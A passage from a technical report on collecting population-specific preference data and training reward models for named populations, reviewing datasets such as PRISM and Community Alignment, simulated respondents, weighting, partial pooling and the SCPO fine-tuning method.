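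A developer should borrow another population's model if the pilot is precise enough to rule out differences that would matter, or if mistakes would do little harm. A finding of "no significant difference" among 50 people does not rule out such differences. If the pilot finds a difference that would change the replies on questions people care about, the population needs its own comparisons. If the result is unclear and mistakes could do serious harm, the developer should enlarge the pilot before deciding. A borrowed model should keep the name of the population that supplied its comparisons, so a model trained on Malaysians' comparisons should still be labelled Malaysian when it is used in Taiwan.

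The same test can show when a model has gone out of date. Each year the developer can ask a new sample of people to compare the same set of pairs, keeping the wording and recruitment unchanged. Once the answers have shifted enough to change the model's replies, the developer can collect a full new set of comparisons.

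## Collecting comparisons from a named population

To build a separate reward model for a population, a developer has to recruit people from it and show them replies in a language they read easily. The replies must differ in ways those people care about, and no group's share of the answers should far exceed its share of the population. Training can't fix mistakes made at this stage, because the reward model learns only from the comparisons it gets. Many developers start from public datasets, so they need to know which populations those datasets can represent.

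### What the public datasets cover

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used the online platform Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, some on any subject they chose and others on their values or a topic that divides people where they live. Up to four language models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening prompt in about 50 words, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This gave 68,371 ratings, each linked to a profile with the person's age, religion, ethnicity and country, so a developer can pick out the ratings from one group.

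Most of the 75 countries in PRISM have very few participants. Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people each in the UK and the US, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The other 900 or so came from 33 smaller national studies, or about 27 people per study. Even a random sample of 27 has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, and these were English-speaking Prolific workers rather than a random sample. PRISM therefore supports cautious claims about such workers in the UK and the US, but provides little evidence about any other country.

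PRISM also shows how much the choice of respondents matters. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels from the American sample, let each panel pick its favorite language model, and looked at how everyone else had rated it. Panels of 10 picked a poor model more often than panels of 100. The models picked by panels of 100 white people did at least as well with the whole sample as the models picked by mixed panels of 100, but people who weren't white rated them lower.

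The ratings and the models that wrote the answers both date from late 2023. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to 530 of the participants in 2025 and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, so the age of the models' answers is probably a bigger problem than the age of the preferences.

Zhang and colleagues collected the Community Alignment dataset in 2025, separately from their survey of 15,000 people. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 hired respondents in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Respondents were told to choose among four replies based on their own preferences, so the data record what people want for themselves. At least ten people judged replies to each of 2,582 prompts. In PRISM, by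 contrast, each person rated answers to their own prompts, so it is hard to tell whether ratings differ because people have different tastes or because they asked about different subjects.

Zhang and colleagues wanted respondents who matched each country's users of generative AI, a narrower group than its general public, but even this was difficult. All respondents needed some English because the instructions were in English, even for those who compared replies in Hindi or Portuguese. In India, 69% of respondents were men. In France, at least 77% had finished some form of higher education. People over 55 struggled with the software, and some needed help by video call.

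To correct part of this, Zhang and colleagues selected a subset in each country that is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, though not on education. In France, the share of people over 55 rises from 8% of 505 respondents to 17% of the 225 in the subset, but both come to about 39 people. The share rose because the subset leaves out younger people, so it adds no information about older ones.

Two other datasets come from opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. Anthropic's *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models* (2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which takes its questions from two international surveys, Pew's Global Attitudes Survey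 and the World Values Survey.

The polls have much better samples than the two datasets of chatbot replies, but their respondents didn't judge any replies. GlobalOpinionQA also gives only national percentages, so a developer can't use it to see how older and younger people in a country differ.

| Data | Who answered | What they judged | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 English speakers on Prolific | Answers to their own prompts | Cautious claims about such people in the UK and US |
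| Community Alignment | 3,603 hired respondents in five countries | Replies to set prompts and to their own | Claims about fairly well-educated AI users who know some English |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | 15,000 people in five national samples | Replies to 60 set prompts | Claims about each country, for those prompts and replies |
| OpinionQA | American poll respondents | Opinion questions | Claims about American opinion, but not about chatbot replies |
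| GlobalOpinionQA | Respondents to international surveys | Opinion questions | Claims about national opinion, but not about chatbot replies |

The survey of 15,000 people comes closest to providing the data needed for a national reward model. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each country to match that country's population on age, gender, education and region, and on race in the United States. But Indian participants answered in Hindi or English, so people who read only Tamil or Bengali could not take part.

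### Replies that nobody was shown

Researchers learn little from a good sample of people if the replies those people choose among, called candidate responses, are all alike. Zhang and colleagues designed their survey to test whether candidate responses are alike in practice.

A Llama model from Meta wrote replies to everyday prompts, such as a request for help with a wedding toast. For each prompt, the researchers picked two replies from opposite ends of one value dimension and one from the middle, and added the model's ordinary reply.

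For 70% of the prompts, the dimension was one of two that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel had derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

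On the first dimension, choosing a secular-rational reply scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. Each person's score was the average across their choices. The second dimension was scored the same way. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts, 20 times each, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge where each answer fell relative to the balanced reply. People's scores varied widely, but nearly all the models' English answers were both secular-rational and self-expressive.

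Zhang and colleagues report that the models' answers match only 41% of human preferences. To get this figure, they took the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The figure measures how much of the range of human values the models cover, and doesn't show that the other 59% would dislike the models' answers.

The scores also leave out every choice of the ordinary Llama reply, which people picked 61% of the time in the United States and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues reasonably excluded it because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so keeping it would have given those values two of the four options. But its popularity suggests that many people choose a reply for reasons unrelated to these values, such as clarity.

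The lack of variety matters because a reward model can't learn a preference that no comparison tests. Suppose a reply's true score is q + ct, where q is its general quality, t is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, and c is how much the population favors religious replies. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people choose reply 1 over reply 2 depends only on (q₁ − q₂) + c(t₁ − t₂). If every candidate is secular, t₁ − t₂ is always 0 and c drops out. A population that strongly likes religious replies (c = 5) and one that strongly dislikes them (c = −5) would then choose with the same probabilities, and more comparisons between secular replies wouldn't tell them apart. The reward model will still score any religious reply it is later given, but that score will come from its base model and incidental effects of training.

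Developers usually generate candidate replies by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its word choice. On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four replies included a traditional one, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. If every reply had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4% (1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 0.15). At that rate, a respondent would have to read about 23 replies to have a 60% chance of seeing a traditional one. Increasing the randomness didn't reliably help, because it varies the wording more than the values.

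### Making the candidates differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which a set that already contains one kind of reply is less likely to contain another of the same kind. They ask one model to write four replies in a single output that "represent diverse values", so the model can take the earlier replies into account as it writes each new one. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

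The researchers then tested whether negatively correlated replies make preferences easier to learn. For the PRISM prompts, they prepared three sets of candidates: independent replies from one Llama model, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and negatively correlated replies from one Llama model. GPT-4o chose the reply that best fitted a given value, and they trained Llama models on its choices.

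Direct preference optimization, one of the methods tested, gave clear results for the larger Llama model when the target was traditional values. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers more traditional than the original's 50% of the time after training on independent replies, no better than chance, compared with 53% for the PRISM replies and 82% for the negatively correlated ones. So one model instructed to vary its replies was more useful than 21 models sampled independently. The gain was smaller for secular-rational values, from about 51% to 64%.

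GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of the candidates, but it shows only that a consistent preference becomes learnable. Human preferences are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues accept that their evidence for the new method is weaker than their evidence against the old one, because they tested the new method on only two dimensions.

The researchers also chose those dimensions. They began with four from the literature and tried them on about 200 people in each country, who could describe a better reply if none of the candidates suited them. They kept the two that divided people most, but those two explained little of the difference between countries. If Brazilians and Indians differ mainly in how direct they like advice to be, candidates that vary in religiosity won't reveal that difference. A pilot in which people write the replies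 they find missing seems the best way to find missing dimensions, provided the developer then adds them.

Language affects the candidate replies as well as the respondents. Some of the 21 models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. A developer who generates candidates in English and then translates them may miss replies that the same model would have written in Hindi.

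### Weighting the answers

Suppose people under 40 make up 70% of a sample but 45% of the population. Reply X is preferred by 60% of people under 40 and 40% of older people. Support for X in the sample is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 54%. Weighting each age group by its share of the population gives 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 49%, so X no longer has a majority.

To apply this in training, the developer multiplies the penalty for each comparison by the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. This weight is 0.45/0.70 = 0.64 for people under 40 and 0.55/0.30 = 1.83 for older people. Training would amplify this seemingly small correction. With the settings from the earlier example about loss, a chatbot would give reply X about 96% of the time without weights and 31% with them.

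The weights must also account for how many comparisons each person makes. The median respondent in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, and the busiest completed 249. Unless the developer divides each person's weight by the number of comparisons they made, the busiest respondent counts nearly ten times as much as the median. Groups can gain influence in the same way. If people under 40 are 45% of respondents but each makes twice as many comparisons as an older person, they supply 62% of the comparisons.

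Weighting makes estimates less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people. In the example, 1,000 weighted respondents give about as much precision as 770 from a sample with the right proportions.

Weighting also assumes that the older people in the sample answer like the older people outside it. The roughly 39 French respondents over 55 were willing to do paid online work and knew some English. Counting each of them twice gives older people more influence, but it also doubles the influence of whatever makes these respondents unusual. Weighting can't represent a group with no one in the sample, such as people who can't read the language of the task, or recover preferences about a kind of reply that no respondent saw.

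### Choosing whom to ask next

Human answers are expensive, so some developers collect them for only part of the data and use a language model to predict the rest. They have to decide whose answers to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that starts with a fixed set of comparisons and a list of people with written profiles. A small language model predicts each person's choice in every comparison, and the method selects which predictions to replace with real answers.

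The method first estimates how wrong each of the small model's predictions is likely to be, using three other models as a reference. Suppose the small model gives a 60% chance that someone prefers the first reply, while the other three average 90%. The expected squared error is 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.18, and asking that person which reply they prefer would remove it.

By these estimates, always asking where the expected error is largest gives the best average accuracy, but the model may still predict some people's preferences badly. Ding and colleagues therefore multiply each expected gain by two factors. One is a fixed weight for any group the developer wants to favor, and the other grows as the model's accuracy for the person falls. With one of their settings, the same improvement counts about 2.5 times as much when predictions for a person score 0.7 as when they score 0.9, where 1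 is perfect.

Ding and colleagues compared language models trained entirely on predicted choices with models trained entirely on correct ones. Using correct choices for 20% of the comparisons, selected by their method, closed 75% to 86% of the gap in average accuracy. But the people in these training experiments and their "correct" choices were synthetic. The researchers used real survey answers, from OpinionQA, only to test the selection step.

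The method could fail for the groups that most need it. It detects errors through disagreement between models, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes about, say, elderly farmers in Bihar. The expected error would then look small, and the farmers would not be asked for comparisons. Spending part of the budget on comparisons from people chosen at random would reveal such mistakes.

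### Simulated respondents

A developer might even survey a language model instead of people. In this method, called "silicon sampling", the model receives a description of a person and answers a survey as that person would. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites an early success by Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real people from an American election survey and got correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with real answers. Miranda and Balbi (2025), in *Simulating Public Opinion*, ran a similar test on ten questions from the 2020 edition of that survey. On most questions, their language model came closer to the overall split of opinion than a standard statistical method trained on real answers, and it predicted individuals' answers about as well.

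In a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could simulate people's chatbot preferences. The 530 returning participants each talked to four chatbots and ranked them, and GPT-4o then simulated the same people in two ways, using their profiles. Average preferences for the four chatbots correlated at 0.98 or higher between real and simulated people. However, a correlation across four chatbots is weak evidence, and one of the two simulations put the top two in the wrong order.

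The results for individuals were much worse. GPT-4o identified a participant's favorite chatbot 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it talked to the chatbots itself. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also favored whichever chatbot came first. In its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, while people slightly preferred the last. It kept to familiar subjects such as remote work, while people also brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

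GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues expect results to improve with better simulators, but newer tests have found a related problem. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) measured how far each real respondent's full set of answers was from the nearest simulated set. On two American surveys, all six language models did worse under the main settings than a crude baseline that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, ignoring any connection between one person's answers. The language models were therefore missing many kinds of real people.

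Simulated people also disagree with each other less than real people do. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) calls this "variance collapse". Real people with the same age, job and religion differ in ways that no profile records, but a simulator has little information beyond the profile. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests that preference training may contribute, since it makes language models' output less varied, but the cause isn't settled.

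This lost disagreement is a serious problem for a reward model. If 60% of older people prefer reply X and the simulator gives every older person the most likely answer, 100% of the simulated answers favor X. Even exaggerating 60% to 90% raises the reward gap from 0.4 to 2.2, and training then amplifies it further. Simulating more people doesn't help, because the same error affects all of their answers.

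The errors are also uneven across groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in Singapore, in which simulated opinions were more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian. Developers are most tempted to simulate groups that are hard to recruit, which may be the groups that language models simulate least accurately.

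Simulated respondents can still help with a pilot, for example by finding prompts where all four candidates are too similar to be worth comparing. Before using simulated answers as training data, a developer should check them against real answers from the same population to the same kinds of prompt. The check should cover the average answers, how much people disagree, and how each person's answers relate to one another. This check still requires recruiting people from the population, though perhaps fewer of them.

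## Training a reward model for one population

A developer who has collected comparisons from a few hundred New Zealanders can build a reward model for that group in several ways, which differ in how much the model shares with the one used for everyone else. The developer could add "the user is from New Zealand" to the prompt of an existing reward model, or train a new one on only the New Zealanders' comparisons. A model that shares more needs less data from the group, but it also reflects more of other people's preferences.

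### Naming the group or giving it a label

Naming the group in the prompt requires no comparisons from its members. The model's scores then depend on what it already associates with the name, which may be a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can be highly sensitive to a group's name and still exaggerate how much the group differs from others.

In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested whether three Llama models could predict which of two replies an individual PRISM participant had preferred, a task where guessing gets 50%. Adding the person's demographic details to the prompt raised the smallest model's accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0%, but the largest model's accuracy fell from 54.4% to 53.9%. The largest model reached 57.8% when the prompt instead contained examples of the person's earlier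 choices.

A developer can also give each group an embedding, a short list of numbers that the reward model takes as input along with the prompt and the reply. Training adjusts these numbers together with the rest of the model, so the developer needs comparisons from several groups and a record of which group made each comparison. The groups share one network, which can learn from all of them what makes a reply clear. A group with few comparisons gets an unreliable embedding, and a group missing from the training data gets none.

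Training can also produce a model that ignores the embedding. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced an influential version of the method for individuals. One network turns a person's past comparisons into an embedding, and a second uses it to score replies. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the first network can end up giving everyone the same embedding. In their simulations, where each user cared about one of four qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness, this happened at every setting they tried. A small Llama model then predicted 57.0% of choices correctly, about the same as an ordinary reward model with no information about users. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy comparisons make the embedding hard to learn, while the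 second network can do well enough from the prompt and reply alone.

To fix this, they invent an opposite for each user, with every choice reversed, and train the first network so that reversed choices give reversed numbers. This raised accuracy to 61.6%. A developer of a population model can run a similar check by replacing New Zealand's embedding with Mexico's. If the scores barely change, the label has almost no effect on them. A larger change shows that the label has an effect, but the scores could still be wrong.

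*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced an early method for groups. It trains a small extra network on many groups, each time giving it some of a group's preferences and having it predict the rest. The developer can then apply the network to a new group by supplying a few examples, without retraining. Predictions are likely to be poor for a group unlike those in the training data.

### Shared reward functions with separate weights

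Groups can also share a set of reward functions, with each group applying its own weights. *PAL* (2024) does something close to this for individuals. It places replies and people in the same abstract space, represents each person as a weighted mixture of a few shared prototypes, and ranks the replies closest to that person highest.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use a simpler formula. They wrote it for individual users, but it works the same way for a group g:

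r_g(x, y) = w₁R₁(x, y) + w₂R₂(x, y) + … + w_K R_K(x, y)

Here R₁ to R_K are the shared reward functions, often called directions, and w₁ to w_K are the group's weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1. These models are called low-rank because K is small.

Suppose one function rewards religious comfort and the other rewards practical advice. A religious reply scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second, while a practical reply scores 0 and 1. For a group with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the religious reply scores 1.4 and the practical one 0.3, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that 75% of the group will choose the religious reply. For a group with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and the formula predicts that 40% will choose it.

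Adding a new group requires little data because the shared functions stay fixed and only the weights change. LoRe starts from an existing reward model that turns each prompt and reply into 4,096 numbers. Fitting a new scoring layer for the group would mean estimating 4,096 weights, while choosing a mixture of five shared functions means estimating four. (The fifth follows because they add up to 1.)

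The drawback is that the model can only represent the new group's preferences as a mixture of those the shared functions already capture. If none of the functions distinguishes formal from informal replies, no weights will make the model favor formal ones. If weights can't be negative, a group that dislikes what one function rewards also needs a function that rewards the opposite. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing negative weights. On simulated users with preset preferences, its method correctly predicted 89% of choices with one shared function. LoRe predicted 51% correctly with one function and needed two to reach similar accuracy.

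LoRe's main result on PRISM has not held up. Bose and colleagues reported 71% accuracy for people whose comparisons had not been used to learn the shared functions, compared with 61% for an ordinary reward model. Eldagla and colleagues then found that the released code formatted the chosen reply as normal text and the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the chosen reply by punctuation alone. With the error corrected, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe had started from. According to private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, the error had affected the published figures.

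Even with the formatting corrected, LoRe can memorize its training data. On Community Alignment, it correctly predicted 99.5% of the comparisons it had trained on but 61% of new ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) keeps the weighted sum but treats each user's weights as uncertain. A score gap of 1.4 normally means an 80% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring reply. If the gap is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2, averaging over its possible values lowers that chance to about 70%. Predictions are therefore less confident for users the model has little information about.

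The older methods have also done badly on real people. Ryan and colleagues tested three of them on 378 PRISM participants, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Variational preference learning predicted 58.2% of choices, Group Preference Optimization 56.5% and PAL 54.2%. An ordinary reward model with no information about individuals predicted 64.3%, though it had the advantage of training on the full dataset while the others used a filtered version. Still, a developer should try an ordinary reward model first.

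These tests concern individuals, and a population supplies far more comparisons than one person does. But population averages also tend to differ less than individuals do, so the extra modeling has less variation to capture.

### Fine-tuning or starting from scratch

A developer can fine-tune a global reward model, one trained on broad, pooled data, by continuing its training on only the group's comparisons. The group's model starts with everything the global model learned, including the preferences of the people who supplied the original data. How far it moves from there depends on the number of comparisons, the size of each training step and when the developer stops. Too little training leaves the model little changed from the global model, while too much causes it to memorize a few respondents' choices.

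Fine-tuning a reward model on a group's preferences can even make it worse at predicting that group's choices. When Oh and colleagues fine-tuned an OpenAssistant reward model on South African comparisons, its accuracy in predicting other South Africans' choices fell from 64.1% to 61.8%.

A fully separate reward model starts from a pretrained language model and learns only from the group's comparisons. It must therefore also learn from them the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as that a reply should answer the question. Other people still influence the reward model indirectly, because they wrote most of the text used in pretraining.

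Few groups have enough data to train a separate reward model. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) extracted 26,876 comparisons from 1,391 PRISM participants, or about 19 each. At that rate, a country with 27 participants has about 520. The ordinary reward model that reached 64.3% in Ryan and colleagues' test was trained on tens of thousands of comparisons from all countries. A separate model makes sense for a large national survey, but for a typical country in PRISM, fine-tuning or fitting a few weights is more realistic.

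### Partial pooling

Any method that combines a small group's data with data from the wider population needs a weight for the group's own answers. Partial pooling makes this weight explicit. It takes a weighted average of the group's result and the overall average, and the group's weight increases as more of its data become available.

Suppose a group chooses reply X in 20 of 30 comparisons, and the overall rate is 50%. The developer treats the overall rate as 60 extra comparisons, 30 of them for X. The estimate for the group is then (20 + 30) / (30 + 60) = 50/90, or 56%, instead of the 67% in its own data. If the group had chosen X in 400 of 600 comparisons, the estimate would be 430/660, or 65%. The group's own data have a weight of one third in the first estimate and 91% in the second.

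The overall rate should count as fewer comparisons when groups differ more. Counting it as 60 is about right if groups' true rates typically lie within 6 or 7 percentage points of it. If they typically lie 15 points away, it should count as only about 10, and the estimate from 20 out of 30 becomes 25/40, or 63%. Developers can estimate this spread from several groups' data, after subtracting the variation expected from sampling error. Thirty comparisons from three people contain less information about a group than 30 comparisons from 30 people.

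Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can reverse a small group's preference. Suppose 60% of people overall choose X, but a small group chooses it in only 12 of 30 comparisons. If pooling gives the overall rate the weight of 60 comparisons, the group's estimate is (12 + 36) / 90, or 53%, so the group appears to favor X. With the settings from the earlier loss example, a chatbot trained on that estimate would give the group X about 94% of the time. If the group had supplied 600 comparisons and still chosen X in 40% of them, the estimate would be 42%, correctly below half. Developers should therefore report when pooling has changed a group's majority, because a few more comparisons are most useful in those cases.

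Raj used partial pooling to account for differences in how people use a rating scale. Two people who like a reply equally might rate it 60 and 85. For each of 1,394 PRISM participants, Raj fitted a line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating, then pulled the line's slope and height towards the average. This reduced the typical error in predicting new ratings by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. Separate lines without pooling reduced it by 7.0%.

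The method needed at least five ratings per person to beat the common line, and with about three it did worse. Unpooled lines needed 20 ratings per person to match the common line. Pooling made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that pooling pulls people with few ratings most strongly towards the average, and recommends checking the effect on minorities if those people come mostly from underrepresented groups.

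These results provide little evidence about which reply people prefer, because most of the improvement came from the height of the line, which cancels out when someone compares two replies. The model still predicted 68.3% of comparisons correctly. Demographic characteristics explained very little of how the lines differed. The clearest link was between gender and height, which accounted for 1.8% of the variation.

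In a low-rank model, a developer can apply partial pooling to the weights. Each group's weights are a common set plus a deviation, and training penalizes large deviations. The more comparisons a group has, the further its weights can move from the common set. Eldagla and colleagues split individual users' weights in this way, but the personal deviations did not reliably improve results on real data.

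### Training on disagreements

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), which Oh and colleagues published in June 2026, is a form of fine-tuning that concentrates on comparisons where a country's respondents disagree with a global reward model. Oh and colleagues tested it on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They excluded countries with 20 or fewer participants, as well as Britain and the United States, which they treated as representing majority opinion. All the comparisons were in English, including those from Chile and Mexico.

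First, the global model scores both replies in each comparison. The reply that the respondent preferred is y₊, the other is y₋, and G is the global model's score. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into p, the probability that the global model gives to the respondent's choice.

The method keeps the comparison only if p is below a threshold. At 0.5, it keeps only disagreements. The tuned version uses 0.7, which adds some weak agreements and keeps about 58% of the data. The aim is to avoid training on preferences that the global model already captures.

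Each remaining comparison then gets a weight:

W = min(exp[(G(x, y₊) − G(x, y₋)) / T], 1)

The weight is 1 if the global model gives the respondent's choice a probability of at least 50%, and it shrinks as the probability falls below that. T controls how quickly it shrinks. With T at 1, the weight is 0.25 for a choice with a probability of 20% and about 0.05 for one with a probability of 5%.

Finally, the country's model, whose scores are written r, starts as a copy of the global model and trains on the weighted comparisons. It uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry penalty multiplied by W:

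penalty = −W × log[1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₋) − r(x, y₊)))]

Oh and colleagues tested each model on people from the same country who were not in the training data. They reported accuracy on all of those people's comparisons and on the distinctive ones alone, meaning those where the person disagreed with the global model. The table gives averages over the seven countries for the OpenAssistant model.

| Training method | All comparisons | Distinctive comparisons |
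|---|---|---|
| Global model, unchanged | 58.55% | 0%, by definition |
| Plain fine-tuning | 62.12% | 27.37% |
| Filtering only | 46.87% | 63.01% |
| Weighting only | 61.13% | 18.21% |
| Filtering and weighting | 62.72% | 40.57% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.42% | 28.69% |

Filtering alone did worse than guessing on the full test. This makes sense, because a model trained only on cases where the global model was wrong can learn to contradict it. The averages imply that the filtered model was right in only about 35% of the cases where respondents agreed with the global model. Weighting limits this problem, and so does the tuned threshold, which lets some cases of agreement back into the training data.

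The tuned method beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 1.3 percentage points and did better in five of the seven countries. That gain is small given the limited evidence for it. The test set contained 15% of each country's participants, or four or five people in a country with 30. Oh and colleagues repeated each run three times, changing only the order of the training data, so their error bars don't measure how much the results depend on who was tested. They also seem to have chosen the tuned settings using the same test comparisons, which would inflate the result.

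The gain mostly disappeared with a newer global model, Tülu 3. The unchanged model scored 62.55%, plain fine-tuning 62.86% and the tuned method 61.79%. Weighting without filtering did best, at 63.01%. Oh and colleagues suggest that the larger model overfits when filtering leaves it with few comparisons.

Filtering also doesn't reduce the number of comparisons a developer has to collect, because the developer can't tell which ones disagree with the global model before collecting them. Oh and colleagues say their method is up to 280% more data-efficient, but that figure refers only to the comparisons used in training.

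### What the controls leave open

Oh and colleagues checked that the choice of comparisons matters. Their filter gave 63.73%, compared with 60.26% for keeping the same number of comparisons at random, with the same weighting. But their controls don't include training a model on one country and testing it on another, so the improvement over the global model might have little to do with nationality. Fine-tuning on Chileans' choices could teach a model what PRISM participants in general like about 50-word replies, and the model might do just as well for Canadians. Tülu 3's results fit this explanation, since a better general model had less to gain.

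A second test used national opinion polls from GlobalOpinionQA. Oh and colleagues turned the models' scores into shares for each answer and measured how closely these matched the real poll results, with 100 being a perfect match. SCPO averaged 89.7, compared with 83.3 for Group Preference Optimization and 83.0 for the global model. The test included only four countries, chosen because SCPO had done best there on PRISM, and in Australia SCPO did slightly worse than the global model. The shares also depend on how spread out a model's scores are, as they did in Elle's test, so part of the gain could come from a change in the scale of the scores.

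### Dampening a minority's strongest disagreements

SCPO gives the least weight to the choices that differ most from the global model. Oh and colleagues justify this by arguing that strong disagreements are more likely to be mistakes, and that those that aren't may reflect biases a model shouldn't learn.

Suppose one choice in ten is a careless click that picks either reply at random, and the rest follow the global model's probabilities. If a respondent picks a reply that the global model gives a 5% probability of being chosen, the chance that it was a careless click is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 53%. If the model gives the reply a 40% probability, the chance is 12%. Under these assumptions, it is reasonable to discount the choice of the 5% reply.

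But this assumes that the group's preferences match the global model's, and the purpose of a population-specific model is to learn whether they do. If 90% of the group prefer the reply that the global model rates at 5%, the chance of a careless click is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 6%. The weighting formula treats this case the same as one where the group agrees with the global model. A religious minority's objection to a blasphemous joke could therefore get almost no weight, even if it is the clearest preference in the group's data.

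Some of the published examples support the second reason. The choices furthest from the global model include a reply about slicing a cheesecake that ends in computer code. Another reply dismisses a political party as one for middle-aged white people, which Oh and colleagues label an unwarranted opinion. The code is obviously a fault, but some respondents may hold the opinion.

The global model can also be wrong. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. They preferred a reply that discussed the language to one that began "I am 58", as if the chatbot were the person asking. The global model strongly favored the second reply, by a gap of 6.25. With T at 1, the Canadian's sensible choice gets a weight of 0.002.

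The weights also don't reflect how strongly respondents felt, although PRISM recorded it. One Canadian rated two replies about Nietzsche 92 and 52, and that comparison gets a weight of 0.25. A Chilean's comparison of two replies about cheating in exams gets a weight of 0.5, even though the ratings, 94 and 93, show almost no preference.

The right amount of dampening depends partly on which test a developer cares about. The untuned combination of filtering and weighting scored 0.7 points lower than the tuned one across all comparisons, but almost 12 points higher on the distinctive ones. For a model meant to represent a particular country, that looks like a good tradeoff. Oh and colleagues see high accuracy on distinctive comparisons as a possible sign of bias. They are right that a perfect score would be suspicious, because some of those comparisons are errors, though nobody knows how many.

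They also tried the reverse, giving strong disagreements extra weight. Accuracy fell to 56.6% on all comparisons and rose to 46.7% on the distinctive ones. This version was extreme. The weights had no upper limit, so the comparison about learning Japanese would count more than 500 times as much as an ordinary one. A gentler option is to raise T. At T = 4, the highest value they tried, accuracy was 60.6% on all comparisons and 37.9% on the distinctive ones, and New Zealand got its best overall result.

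A better way to find out which disagreements are real is to show the same pair to more people from the group. If nine out of ten make the same choice, carelessness is a very unlikely explanation, and the comparison should keep its full weight. If they split evenly, the original choice is weak evidence of the group's preference. Community Alignment allows this check for many prompts, but PRISM mostly doesn't. A developer can still exclude a real preference as harmful, but should do so openly.

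## Separating one population's preferences from everyone else's

A reward model can separate New Zealanders' preferences from everyone else's in three senses. It can have separate data, meaning that every comparison came from a New Zealander. It can isolate the specific component, which is the part of New Zealanders' preferences that sets them apart. Or it can have no leakage, meaning that its scores would stay the same if people outside New Zealand wanted different things. A model trained only on New Zealanders' comparisons is separate in the first sense but may not be in the other two.

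Separate data doesn't by itself isolate the specific component, because New Zealanders' choices also reflect preferences that nearly everyone shares. A chatbot needs those shared preferences, so its developer has no reason to remove them. The specific component is more useful for explaining how two populations differ. It can't be free of outside influence, because what sets New Zealanders apart depends on what everyone else prefers. For a developer who wants the model to represent New Zealanders, the main concern is leakage, which separate data doesn't prevent.

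### Leakage from the base model

A reward model starts as a copy of a language model that learned from text by people all over the world. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this starting point in ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. They wrote 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of them about the worst thing. They had each reward model score a long list of single words as answers, then ranked the words by score.

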